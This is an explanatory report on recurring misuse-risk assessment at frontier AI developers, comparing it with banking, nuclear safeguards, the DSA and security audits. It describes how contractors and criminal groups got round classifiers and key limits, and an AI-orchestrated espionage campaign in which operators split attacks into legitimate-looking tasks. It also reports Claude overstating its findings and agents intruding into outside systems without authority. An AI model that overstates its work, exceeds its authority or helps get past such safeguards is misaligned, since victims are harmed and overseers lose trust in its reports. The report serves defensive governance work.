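# Periodic risk assessment of the misuse of compute and model access at frontier AI developers

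## What can be misused, by whom, and how an assessment cycle works

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They own or rent large computing clusters, hold the models trained on them, and run the servers through which customers and staff use those models. People can misuse the clusters, models and servers, for example to plan a weapon, break into a network, or train a model that nobody at the company approved. A periodic risk assessment is a recurring review in which the developer lists the ways such misuse could happen, estimates how likely and how harmful each would be, decides what to do about them, and goes through the list again some months later or when something goes wrong. Banks and nuclear inspectors have run similar programmes for decades, but the practice is new at AI companies.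 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Risk Report only in February 2026.

### The three assets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes the usual safeguards: training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones), tiers of access with identity checks, and release in stages. Classifiers and access tiers run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a thief who runs the weights elsewhere. The trained refusals remain in the stolen weights but are easy to remove. According to the Forum, fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo them.

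Theft of weights is also permanent. As Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out, it takes the model out of the developer's control entirely, and the new holder can strip its safety training, misuse it at scale or put it to work on AI research. Developers seem to take the point. Of the twelve company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), eleven cover the security of weights. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.)

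API access lets someone use a model through the developer's servers without holding its weights. An abuser can get answers and finished work this way. The developer can log the requests, block some of them and close the account, but it can't take back what the abuser has already obtained. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber attacks and biological misuse. These are only the cases Anthropic caught, so they don't show how many it missed.

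The value of API access depends a good deal on which version of a model it reaches. Developers keep helpful-only models, which lack the training that makes the public model refuse harmful requests, mostly to test what a model could do if misused. Staff also get new models before the public does. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Some models may never be released. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had a further model in August that it did not plan to release.

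Compute is processing capacity, usually counted in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. An abuser can use it to train or run something that nobody approved, such as a copied model without its refusals or thousands of copies of a model at once. Stolen frontier weights are of little use without compute. This makes the developer's own cluster attractive to an insider, because the weights are already there and nothing has to leave the company's network. Yet compute gets the least attention of the three. METR's list of nine elements that the company policies have in common does not include control over who may run what on the developer's own clusters. Delaney and colleagues touch on compute mainly as something that AI systems will need for research. An assessor who starts from the published policies could easily leave it out.

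### The people who could misuse them

| Actor | Compute | Model weights | Access to running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Rented capacity and fine-tuning jobs, within the limits of the service | None, unless the developer publishes the weights | Public versions with safeguards on, which some customers try to trick |
| Outsiders with stolen access | Jobs under someone else's credentials | A copy, if the intrusion reaches the storage | Another user's account or key, with every exemption it carries |
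| Staff and contractors | Unapproved jobs that look like ordinary work | Direct reading or copying, for those whose jobs require it | Early, stronger and helpful-only versions |
| Company leaders | Power to order a job or to waive its review | Power to grant access or order a transfer | Power to exempt themselves or a small circle from rules and logging |

The groups lower in the table face fewer safeguards. A customer faces nearly all of them. An outsider with a stolen key faces the ones that applied to the key's owner, which may be very few if the owner was a safety tester. Staff and contractors need broad access to do their work, and Delaney and colleagues note that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

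Leaders get their own row because they can overrule the people who operate the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, says that developers whose models could automate AI research will probably need controls on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". One reason it gives is that internal tools carry fewer restrictions than public products. Anthropic recommends these controls for the whole industry but declines to commit to them on its own, so the recommendation is not evidence that any developer has them today.

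Misuse here means misuse by people. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can also act without authority, as in the four intrusions into outside systems that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Why a model would do that is a separate question with its own literature, but an assessor of human misuse still has to know about it, because the same permissions determine what employees and agents can reach and the same logs record what both do. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) makes the case for government agencies, where the risk from a model with inside access can be functionally indistinguishable from that posed by a human insider. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work in a single system and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by both people and models. Delaney and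 colleagues likewise assess people and models under the same headings of means, motive and opportunity. The evidence differs most for motive, for which assessors can use background checks on a contractor and behavioural experiments on a model.

### One cycle, followed through one entry

The programme works from a risk register, a maintained list of misuse scenarios. Each scenario describes how an actor could use an asset, through a series of steps, to cause harm. The entry below and its numbers are fictional, but it is based on a real case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. This access remained open for several weeks. For about two of them, it included Mythos Preview, running without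 the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Contractor misuses a helpful-only model |
| Actor | Tester employed by an outside vendor |
| Asset | API access to a helpful-only version of an unreleased model |
| Steps | Copies the key from the testing tool; works outside the tool; seeks help with a biological weapon over several weeks |
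| Harm | An attack with mass casualties |
| Inherent risk (before safeguards) | 2% a year that a contractor tries this and gets substantial help; catastrophic severity |
| Safeguards | Classifier on biology requests, expected to stop four attempts in five; log review, expected to stop half of the rest in time |
| Residual risk (after safeguards) | 0.2% a year; same severity |
| Priority | High |
| Owner | The manager of the vendor testing platform, by name |
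| Open action | Separate the controls for blocking and logging, by 30 November 2026 |
| Risk indicators | Number of contractors with helpful-only access; share of their exchanges in the log; keys in use outside the testing tool |
| Triggers for early review | New model on the platform; new vendor; any gap in the log; a near miss |
| Next scheduled review | 15 January 2027 |
| Independent check | Internal audit tests the classifier and the log before that review |

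The cycle begins with identification, which mostly means finding out who can access what. Delaney and colleagues want developers to count the employees and contractors at each level of access, and to count separately those who can use versions with reduced safety filters. Anthropic's February assessment went wrong at this step. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where people rate and test model answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The February report had left these platforms out as a place where misuse could occur, so it contained no scenario for them whose risk could be estimated.

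Estimators next assess the risk twice, first without safeguards and then with them. In the sample entry, the risk without safeguards is 2% a year. The classifier lets one attempt in five through and log review misses half of those, so the residual risk is 2% × 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.2% a year. This calculation assumes that the two safeguards won't fail for the same reason. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, one internal setting switched off both blocking and logging. The same fault in the sample entry would put the risk back at 2%, ten times the figure in the register, and nobody would see the misuse. Estimators therefore have to ask what single change could disable several safeguards. They also need to ask how much the model adds to what is already public, a comparison Delaney and colleagues recommend. If a helpful-only model gives a would-be attacker little beyond what public models offer, the 2%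 is too high.

Assessors rank the entry against all the others. A 0.2% chance of mass casualties should probably rank above the near-certainty that someone will run a small fraud through a stolen account, even though the fraud will generate far more alerts. Permanence also matters, so a scenario in which an outsider obtains the model weights should rank above one that the developer can end by revoking a key.

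The developer then decides which safeguards to add and who is responsible for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on allocating responsibility for risk management. In the sample entry, the owner is the manager of the testing platform, because that person can revoke keys and change the logging. A policy team could describe the risk better but be unable to act on it outside working hours.

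Monitoring covers the period between reviews. If the number of contractors with helpful-only access rises from 40 to 400, the 2% estimate is out of date even if all 400 behave perfectly. A fall in the share of logged exchanges is worse, because it weakens both a safeguard and the evidence about that safeguard.

Developers reassess the risk on a scheduled date, or earlier if a trigger occurs. Laws in California and New York now affect how often scheduled reassessments take place. The Mythos Preview case shows why a new model should be a trigger. Contractors had already found an access path, and the same path led to Mythos Preview once the model arrived. Delaney and colleagues propose that if means, motive or opportunity has grown since the last report, the old argument for safety no longer holds and the developer must make a new one.

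Last, someone who doesn't own the entry checks it. This can be internal audit (a unit that reports to the board on whether safeguards work), an outside auditor, or outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The value of a check depends on what the checkers can see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of Anthropic's August report for METR. They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a report can find a weak argument, but they would need the logs to find out that the logging in the sample entry was off.

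### Why one test before release is not enough

Periodic assessments differ from the tests developers run before releasing a model. A pre-release test checks what one model can do and whether its safeguards hold at the time, while a periodic assessment covers the whole company at a given date, including all the models it runs and everyone who can access them. Anthropic reports the two separately. It publishes a system card with test results at each release, and expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The Risk Reports explain how capabilities, threats and active safeguards fit together and give an overall level of risk. Most developers accept that testing has to continue in some form. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared cover when and how often to evaluate, typically during training, before deployment and afterwards.

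The results of a pre-release test start to go out of date immediately. The model changes, especially inside the company. Delaney and colleagues describe a stream of short-lived internal variants, each hardly different from the last, that can add up to a system notably riskier than the one the developer assessed. The users also change, as vendors hire new staff and customers share keys. Developers patch safeguards when someone finds a way past them, and loosen them when they block too many legitimate questions. Attackers can practise on the released model for as long as they like.

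Tests also become less useful over time. According to Axios, Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment of the unreleased model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability.

One reasonable objection is that a full assessment every few months will overwhelm the people who do it and turn into paperwork. Delaney and colleagues partly address this by proposing that a developer could reuse expensive studies that remain valid, and that a routine quarterly report could largely reaffirm the previous one when little has changed. That seems right for the expensive studies, but it is riskier for the list of who has access to what, which takes little work to update and was the part that failed in February.

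Repeating the assessment at least gave Anthropic a chance to correct itself. The Next Web reports that the company had a model scan every human turn from the eleven months without classifiers, and that the scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 remained. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and concluded that other unknown gaps of the same kind were now more likely.

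## Recurring risk programmes in banking, nuclear safeguards, online platforms and information security

Anthropic's February assessment failed because its list omitted a group of platforms. Other industries had this kind of failure long before AI developers did. Four of their programmes follow roughly the cycle described above, but they concentrate on different parts of it.

| Step | Banking | Nuclear safeguards | Online platforms (EU) | Information security |
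|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes on the list | Customers, products, services and places that criminals could use to move money | All uranium and plutonium, by weight and form | Ways the service could harm users or society | Information the company holds, and threats to it |
| How items rank | The bank's own judgement | Amount needed for a bomb, and time needed to make one | Severity and probability | The company's own criteria |
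| What staff measure between reviews | Transactions | Stock movements, seals, camera footage | Complaints and removals of content | Incidents and access rights |
| How often reviews happen | Usually yearly, with no fixed legal interval | Monthly to yearly, depending on the material | Yearly, and before major new features | At intervals the company plans, with a yearly outside visit |
| Who checks | An independent tester, then government examiners | International inspectors with their own instruments | An audit firm, then the European Commission | A certification body or accounting firm |

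### Banking

Money launderers move criminal proceeds through accounts to make the money's origin hard to trace. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws require US banks to run a programme against this. FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau in charge of the Act, dates the basic design to 1992, when Congress set out internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. Banks must also understand what each customer uses the bank for and keep monitoring the relationship. This is called customer due diligence.

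Examiners expect banks to have an overall BSA/AML (Bank Secrecy Act and anti-money laundering) risk assessment, although it is not currently a specific legal requirement. The FFIEC's *BSA/AML Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the manual that US bank regulators share, describes two steps. The bank lists its products, services, customers and places of business, and then examines the data behind each item. In the manual's example, two banks each send 100 international transfers a day. At one, about 90% are recurring, well-documented payments for long-term customers. At the other, 90% are one-off payments or payments for people who aren't customers, so the banks' risks may differ even though they send the same number of transfers. An AI developer that only counts the contractors with access to a helpful-only model would miss similar differences, such as whether testers repeat one narrow task or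 can ask the model anything.

The FFIEC does not expect banks to use any particular method to rank risks, and says that no single indicator determines whether a risk is high or low. A bank may give some factors more weight than others, and sound practice is to write the weights down. Congress has added the principle that banks should direct attention and money to higher-risk customers and activities rather than lower-risk ones.

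Between reviews, software checks payments against a set of rules and each customer's usual behaviour, and analysts investigate whatever it flags. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. Long-standing federal rules give the bank 30 days from detecting the activity to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The threshold is $5,000 for suspected money laundering and for other crimes with an identifiable suspect, and $25,000 for other crimes without one. No minimum applies when the suspect is one of the bank's employees or directors.

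A single report often means little, and much of the value comes from combining many reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a FinCEN analysis in September used 33,904 reports to identify about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity linked to overseas investment scams, which no single bank could have done from its own accounts.

A bank's anti-money-laundering programme is checked by an independent tester and then by government examiners. The tester reports directly to the board, or to a board committee made up mostly of outside directors. The FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program* allows bank employees to do the testing if they don't work in the function being tested. Outside consultants who helped write the policies shouldn't test them either. The tester also checks whether the systems that supply the programme's information are complete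 and accurate. No rule sets how often testing must happen, but the manual gives every 12 to 18 months as an example. The FFIEC's *Scoping and Planning* explains that examiners use the bank's risk assessment and test results to plan their own work. If the bank has no adequate risk assessment, the examiners have to write one themselves.

Regulators began to loosen and rearrange this system in 2025. In OCC (2025), the regulator of national banks tells examiners of community banks to scale their scrutiny to each bank's risk profile and lets them rely on the bank's own independent testing where appropriate. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would go much further by making risk assessment an explicit duty for banks and requiring a prompt update after any change that the bank knows, or has reason to know, significantly alters its risks. Examples include new products, new types of customer and mergers.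 The proposal would still set no fixed interval for updates. FinCEN also withdrew its 2024 proposal, which had drawn complaints that it would add a box-ticking exercise for banks that already assess their risks.

The same proposal would make it harder to punish banks. FinCEN distinguishes between establishing a programme, which means designing it properly and keeping the design current, and carrying it out. A bank that fails to establish its programme could still face any sanction, but one that has done so would face major action only for "significant or systemic" failures to carry it out. Bank regulators acting under FinCEN's delegated authority would also have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' written notice before taking significant supervisory action.

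FinCEN justifies the new threshold by arguing that examiners have spent too much effort on technical defects, which leads banks to spend money on low-priority work. It says it doesn't want "paper programs" either. That seems fair, but the threshold would only work if somebody notices a systemic failure while it is still growing. One of FinCEN's examples is a monitoring system that fails to capture material volumes of transactions, as TD Bank's did for years before its guilty plea in 2024. FinCEN says warnings usually come from independent tests, examiners' comments, indicators such as backlogs, and the staff who run the programme. A bank that failed to reasonably address such warnings would risk action even under the new rule. So would a bank that left its programme unchanged after its risks shifted significantly, because FinCEN would count that as a failure of design.

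The programme rules are not yet binding. Morrison Foerster still described them as proposals in late October 2026, by which time the Federal Reserve had issued a draft matching those of the other regulators. K2 Integrity (2026), a compliance consultancy, notes that the final rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it. In November FinCEN also proposed changes to customer due diligence. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* (2026), these would confirm that banks needn't identify a company's owners again each time it opens another account. Ongoing monitoring and customer risk profiles would stay mandatory.

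### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Here the list is an inventory of the material itself. The plant operator divides the site into areas, weighs and samples what enters and leaves each one, and takes a full physical inventory, typically once a year. If the books don't balance at the end of a period, the difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

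MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 990 kg and finds 505 kg at the end. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 500 + 1,000 − 990 − 505 = 5 kg.

The 5 kg could be missing without anyone having taken it, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some plutonium stays behind in pipes and filters. Inspectors therefore need to know how large a MUF measurement error alone could produce. Suppose the standard error is 1 kg for each of the two stock figures and 2 kg for each of the two flows. If the errors are independent, they combine to √(1² + 2² + 2² + 1²), or about 3.2 kg. An inspector willing to accept a false alarm in 5% of periods would set the alarm at 1.645 times that, or about 5.2 kg, just above the 5 kg in the example. A real loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 81% of the time,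 and a loss of about 10.4 kg would do so 95% of the time.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much plutonium is dangerous. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. The agency pairs each quantity with a timeliness goal, which is how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

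| Material | Significant quantity | Approximate time to turn it into weapon components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The timeliness goal roughly follows the time a state would need to make the material usable in a weapon, so separated plutonium requires a check about once a month and low-enriched uranium once a year. Inspectors schedule each check early enough that discovering misuse of the material would still help prevent harm. The IAEA may relax some of these goals for a state in which it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

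The figures in the table are less certain than they look. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer would need less than the official 8 kg. Losses also become harder to detect by measurement as plants grow. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a combined measurement error of 1% of throughput, the standard error is 80 kg. A single yearly balance would then have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 260 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. More frequent balances help, but small errors in the same direction still add up. Inspectors at such plants therefore also rely heavily on seals and cameras, which can reveal that someone opened a container even when measurements can't show that anything is missing.

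Nuclear safeguards also place less trust in the reporting party than banking rules do. The operator keeps the books and the state reports them, but the state might itself be diverting the material. IAEA inspectors therefore take their own samples, apply their own seals and compare the results with the declarations. Banking supervision relies more on what the bank reports, though examiners can test it. The nuclear approach is a better fit for an AI developer whose leaders could order a transfer of weights or waive a review.

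### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover four categories: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, civic debate and public security; and harm to public health, minors, well-being and victims of gender-based violence. Companies must consider the severity and probability of each risk. They must also consider how people could deliberately manipulate the service, including through fake accounts and automation, which makes the exercise similar to a misuse assessment.

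Between assessments, the companies publish content moderation figures every six months. They must also have an internal compliance unit, independent of operations, whose head reports directly to the management body. This arrangement would also be useful for a risk register, because a risk owner who can report only to the product team may find it hard to report that the product is causing the risk.

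Article 37 adds a yearly audit by an independent firm, which the platform chooses and pays for. The auditor examines each obligation and gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than plain "positive", the auditor makes recommendations, and the platform has a month to report what it has done about them or justify doing something else.

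The first large batch of audit reports appeared in late 2024. Many auditors found the platform compliant with most of the obligations they examined but still gave a negative overall opinion, because the Commission's audit rules require one if the platform fails even one obligation. A negative opinion is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a service is. It could reflect a serious flaw in the risk assessment or a defect in an advertising archive, and readers have to check the individual findings to learn which. The strict rule does at least stop a company from offsetting one bad failure with many small successes.

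Auditors can establish that the platform produced its assessment on time and covered the four headings. They have a much harder time judging whether the assessment reached the right answer, because the Act doesn't define how much systemic risk is acceptable and there is no outside benchmark like the 8 kg of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, describes this as a first for an AI chatbot. ChatGPT was well above the user threshold, with a reported 159 million monthly users in the EU (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026). OpenAI had four months to comply. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million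 users* (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December 2026, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027. No audit of ChatGPT under the Act exists yet.

The designation will probably cover only part of what a misuse programme needs to cover, because it applies to public services with large audiences. A helpful-only model with 50 internal users would never reach the threshold, however dangerous it was, and the duties don't obviously extend to stolen weights or to staff who run unapproved jobs on the company's cluster.

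### Information security

Software suppliers often use ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, to show customers that they will look after their data. A company decides which parts of the business to include, lists the risks to the information there, gives each risk an owner and chooses safeguards. It compares these with the standard's reference list of 93 safeguards and explains any it leaves out. It must redo the risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur. It also runs internal audits and management reviews.

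A certification body first checks that the documents are in order, then visits to see whether practice matches them. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a fuller audit before renewal. This spreads the work sensibly, since the yearly audits can sample parts of the system and the renewal audit covers all of it. But a gap in a part the auditor didn't sample could last a long time unless the company finds it first.

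An accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers whether the safeguards are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and any exceptions. An auditor might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check how quickly the company closed their accounts. For a misuse programme, a Type 2 report is much more informative, because a safeguard can be well designed and still be off for most of the year.

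Anthropic and OpenAI list ISO/IEC 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type 2 reports for their commercial services. Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's models, also has both. Anthropic is also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI systems. These certificates and reports are evidence that a company can run a recurring process, keep records and let outsiders inspect them. Much of what they cover also matters for misuse, especially access rights, logging and procedures for departing staff.

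The two security certificates don't tell a reader whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights, or whether a research lead could start a large training run without a second person's approval. Neither document includes a test of how much help a model gives to someone planning a biological attack. An auditor could also have missed the gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms without doing anything wrong. A security audit normally covers missing logs, but only if the platform is in scope and in the sample, and neither standard requires a classifier on biology requests. Anyone relying on such a certificate should first read its scope.

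Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared seven US security regimes, in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to draw lessons for AI developers. They found that the regimes depend on capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement, and that security gaps are more frequent when one of these is weak. They judged that a voluntary certification scheme run by the AI industry would achieve only a medium-low level of security, while government-enforced standards would achieve a high level at a much greater cost to companies. These ratings are best read as informed opinion, because they rest on case studies and interviews rather than measured rates of theft. The medium-low rating is consistent with the design of ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, under which a company with a bad result may lose customers but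 no regulator makes it fix the problem.

### What carries over to AI developers, and what does not

The completeness check is probably the most useful practice to borrow from these programmes. Independent testers at a bank check whether the monitoring systems receive all the data they should, and nuclear operators try to account for every kilogram of material. An AI developer could compare the number of exchanges its models handled with the number that passed through its classifiers. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, the difference would have been all 133 million exchanges. The developer would not need to predict what an attacker might want, but it would need to count the exchanges independently of the classifiers, because the comparison would miss any platform absent from both counts.

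Reviews prompted by change would also suit AI developers, who need them more than banks do. A bank might add a product or buy a competitor a few times a year, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends periodic deep reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. It also recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when they no longer apply. A finding that contractors can't reach unreleased models would then expire when somebody adds a new model to their platform, even if nobody remembers that the finding depended on which models were there.

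Pooling reports of suspicious customers would be valuable, but AI developers do not yet have a common agency to which they must send them, so someone banned by one company can try the next. Pooling is difficult partly because a suspicious conversation with a model is harder to put into a standard form than a bank transfer, which has a sum, a sender and a recipient that every bank records in much the same way. The conversation may also contain a lot of private material unrelated to the suspicion.

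Material accountancy fails for model weights, because someone can copy them without anything going missing. Suppose a developer keeps three authorised copies of a model and an insider makes a fourth on a private drive. The developer still finds three copies at the end of the month, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. Better measurement wouldn't help, because the developer doesn't count copies on that drive. A form of material accountancy can work for compute, because chips are physical objects with finite hours of use. For weights, the closest nuclear equivalents are seals and cameras, because the developer has to control who can open the files and monitor what leaves the network.

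Developers would have much less time to respond to stolen weights than states have to respond to stolen plutonium. The timeliness goals let inspectors check plutonium monthly because a thief needs time to turn it into a weapon, during which other states can respond. Stolen weights are already usable, and a thief with enough chips ready could be running the model within hours. No schedule of periodic reviews is fast enough to catch that, but reviews can find weaknesses before anyone uses them. For theft of weights, the programme therefore has to rely mostly on prevention. Developers have more time to notice API abuse, because an abuser usually has to keep coming back.

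There is no agreed figure for a dangerous quantity of model access. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, although experts dispute the exact number. The danger of access to a model depends on the model's version and on what the user already knows. One answer to an expert stuck on a single step might matter more than a million exchanges with someone who can't use the answers. The obvious counts don't capture this. The Digital Services Act's figure of 45 million users measures reach. Some AI laws use the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, which indicates a model's size but not who can access it.

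Developers therefore have to set their own alert thresholds, much as banks do, but with far fewer known cases to calibrate them against. Two companies could reasonably give different ratings to the same contractor with the same access. An outside assessor can ask each company to write down its threshold and the reasons for it, and can test whether the system raises an alert at that level. The assessor can't yet say that the threshold itself is too high, because there is no standard comparable to the 8 kg of plutonium that IAEA inspectors use.

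## How customers and outsiders abuse model access and rented compute

Misuse of API access leaves records on the developer's own servers, so customer misuse is the easiest part of a risk register to support with evidence. The developer's own abuse investigations give the most detail, including prompts and payment records that nobody else holds. Other developers' threat reports describe actors that the developer hasn't encountered or noticed. OpenAI has published such reports for two and a half years, including *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October 2026. Incident databases collect cases from the press and company reports, so they cover many cases but in little detail. Developers rely on experts for harms that nobody has documented yet. The Frontier Model Forum calls this threat modelling and says that knowing an actor's skills and resources helps identify which safeguards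 that actor could get round.

### Turning a case into a scenario

A company has usually banned the actor by the time it writes up a case, so the risk register entry has to describe the next actor. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a Russian-speaking criminal group that used to break into hotel-booking and financial platforms had got into a test system at an AI vendor and taken the vendor's keys to several developers' models. The group used the keys for further intrusions and attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

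| Field | In the case | In the register |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One group with experience of hotel systems | Any outsider able to break into a vendor |
| Asset | One vendor's keys | Any key held outside the developer |
| Reach | Public models only | The strongest model that any vendor's key can open |
| Harm | Intrusions carried out under the vendor's name | Misuse of an unreleased model under a vendor's name |
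| Safeguard to test | Every route to the unreleased model failed | Whether each vendor's key is limited to the models the vendor needs |

The assessor then changes one element at a time and asks whether the result is still plausible. Here the most important element to change is which models the key gives access to. The data-labelling contractors used a key to reach Mythos Preview, so an outsider who stole that key could have too. Neither case alone shows a criminal group using an unreleased model, but together they justify an entry for that scenario.

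An entry such as "An outsider misuses a model" is too general to test, because it covers every case in this section. A reasonable rule is to put two cases in the same entry if the same safeguards would stop both.

### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack by GTG-1002, a group Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. The operators lied about their purpose and split the attack into tasks that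 each looked legitimate. Anthropic detected them in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained, and spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning the accounts it found. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse.

The 80–90% figure is the share of the work that Claude did. It doesn't show that the group caused five or ten times as much damage as it would have without Claude. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

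By 2026 criminals and lone activists were working in the same way. Anthropic describes one French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and got inside at least 14. In about 34 hours, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers of one software company. According to Anthropic, none of the 2026 operations depended on a technique new to defenders. The model mainly replaced labour. An assessor who still assumes that only a state agency can attack dozens of organisations at once will therefore underestimate the entry's probability.

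When the model itself runs the attack, the provider can see the commands and much of their output. It can't see what the attackers do with other models, and it may never learn what happened to the victims. Classifiers and account bans are the main safeguards. Tiered access also helps, because a legitimate security tester may send the same request as a criminal. The provider can reserve the riskiest help for testers whose identity and employer it has checked.

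### Fraud and influence operations

Fraud can be almost impossible to detect from a single conversation. A China-based app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 such profiles, which had talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Users paid for messages and matches. The instructions given to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed how the studio made money or that it was deceiving people. Other companies' models generated the profile pictures and the short replies that hired workers sent.

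A classifier that reads one exchange at a time will probably miss this kind of fraud. Checks on the business behind the accounts are more likely to catch it because they can connect thousands of conversations to one studio. Most of the studio's accounts came from networks that resell access, so a search for linked accounts could find them without detecting the fraud itself.

Influence operations are campaigns that secretly try to shape public opinion. Model providers can sometimes see them earlier than social media companies can, while the operators are still writing the material. Providers lose this advantage once an operation goes live. Anthropic can then no longer see the operation directly and has to rely on public reporting and other companies' data. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, and the exceptions were mostly from operations backed by a state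 broadcaster.

OpenAI found a more successful influence operation in October 2026. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently believed the work was genuine. OpenAI rated the operation's public impact five out of six, its highest rating so far, because there was evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly as a result. A separate Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets under seven invented names.

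The Russian operators also used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their achievements. These reports are unreliable evidence of harm because the operators had asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved, and OpenAI couldn't confirm all of their claims. An assessor should score the harm from evidence outside the platform, such as the published articles, and treat an operator's own account as self-promotion.

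### Biological and chemical weapons

Public evidence on biological misuse has come mainly from trials. Researchers give one group of volunteers a model and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. These trials can measure how much a model helps those volunteers with that task, but not whether anyone is actually using a model to try to get a biological weapon.

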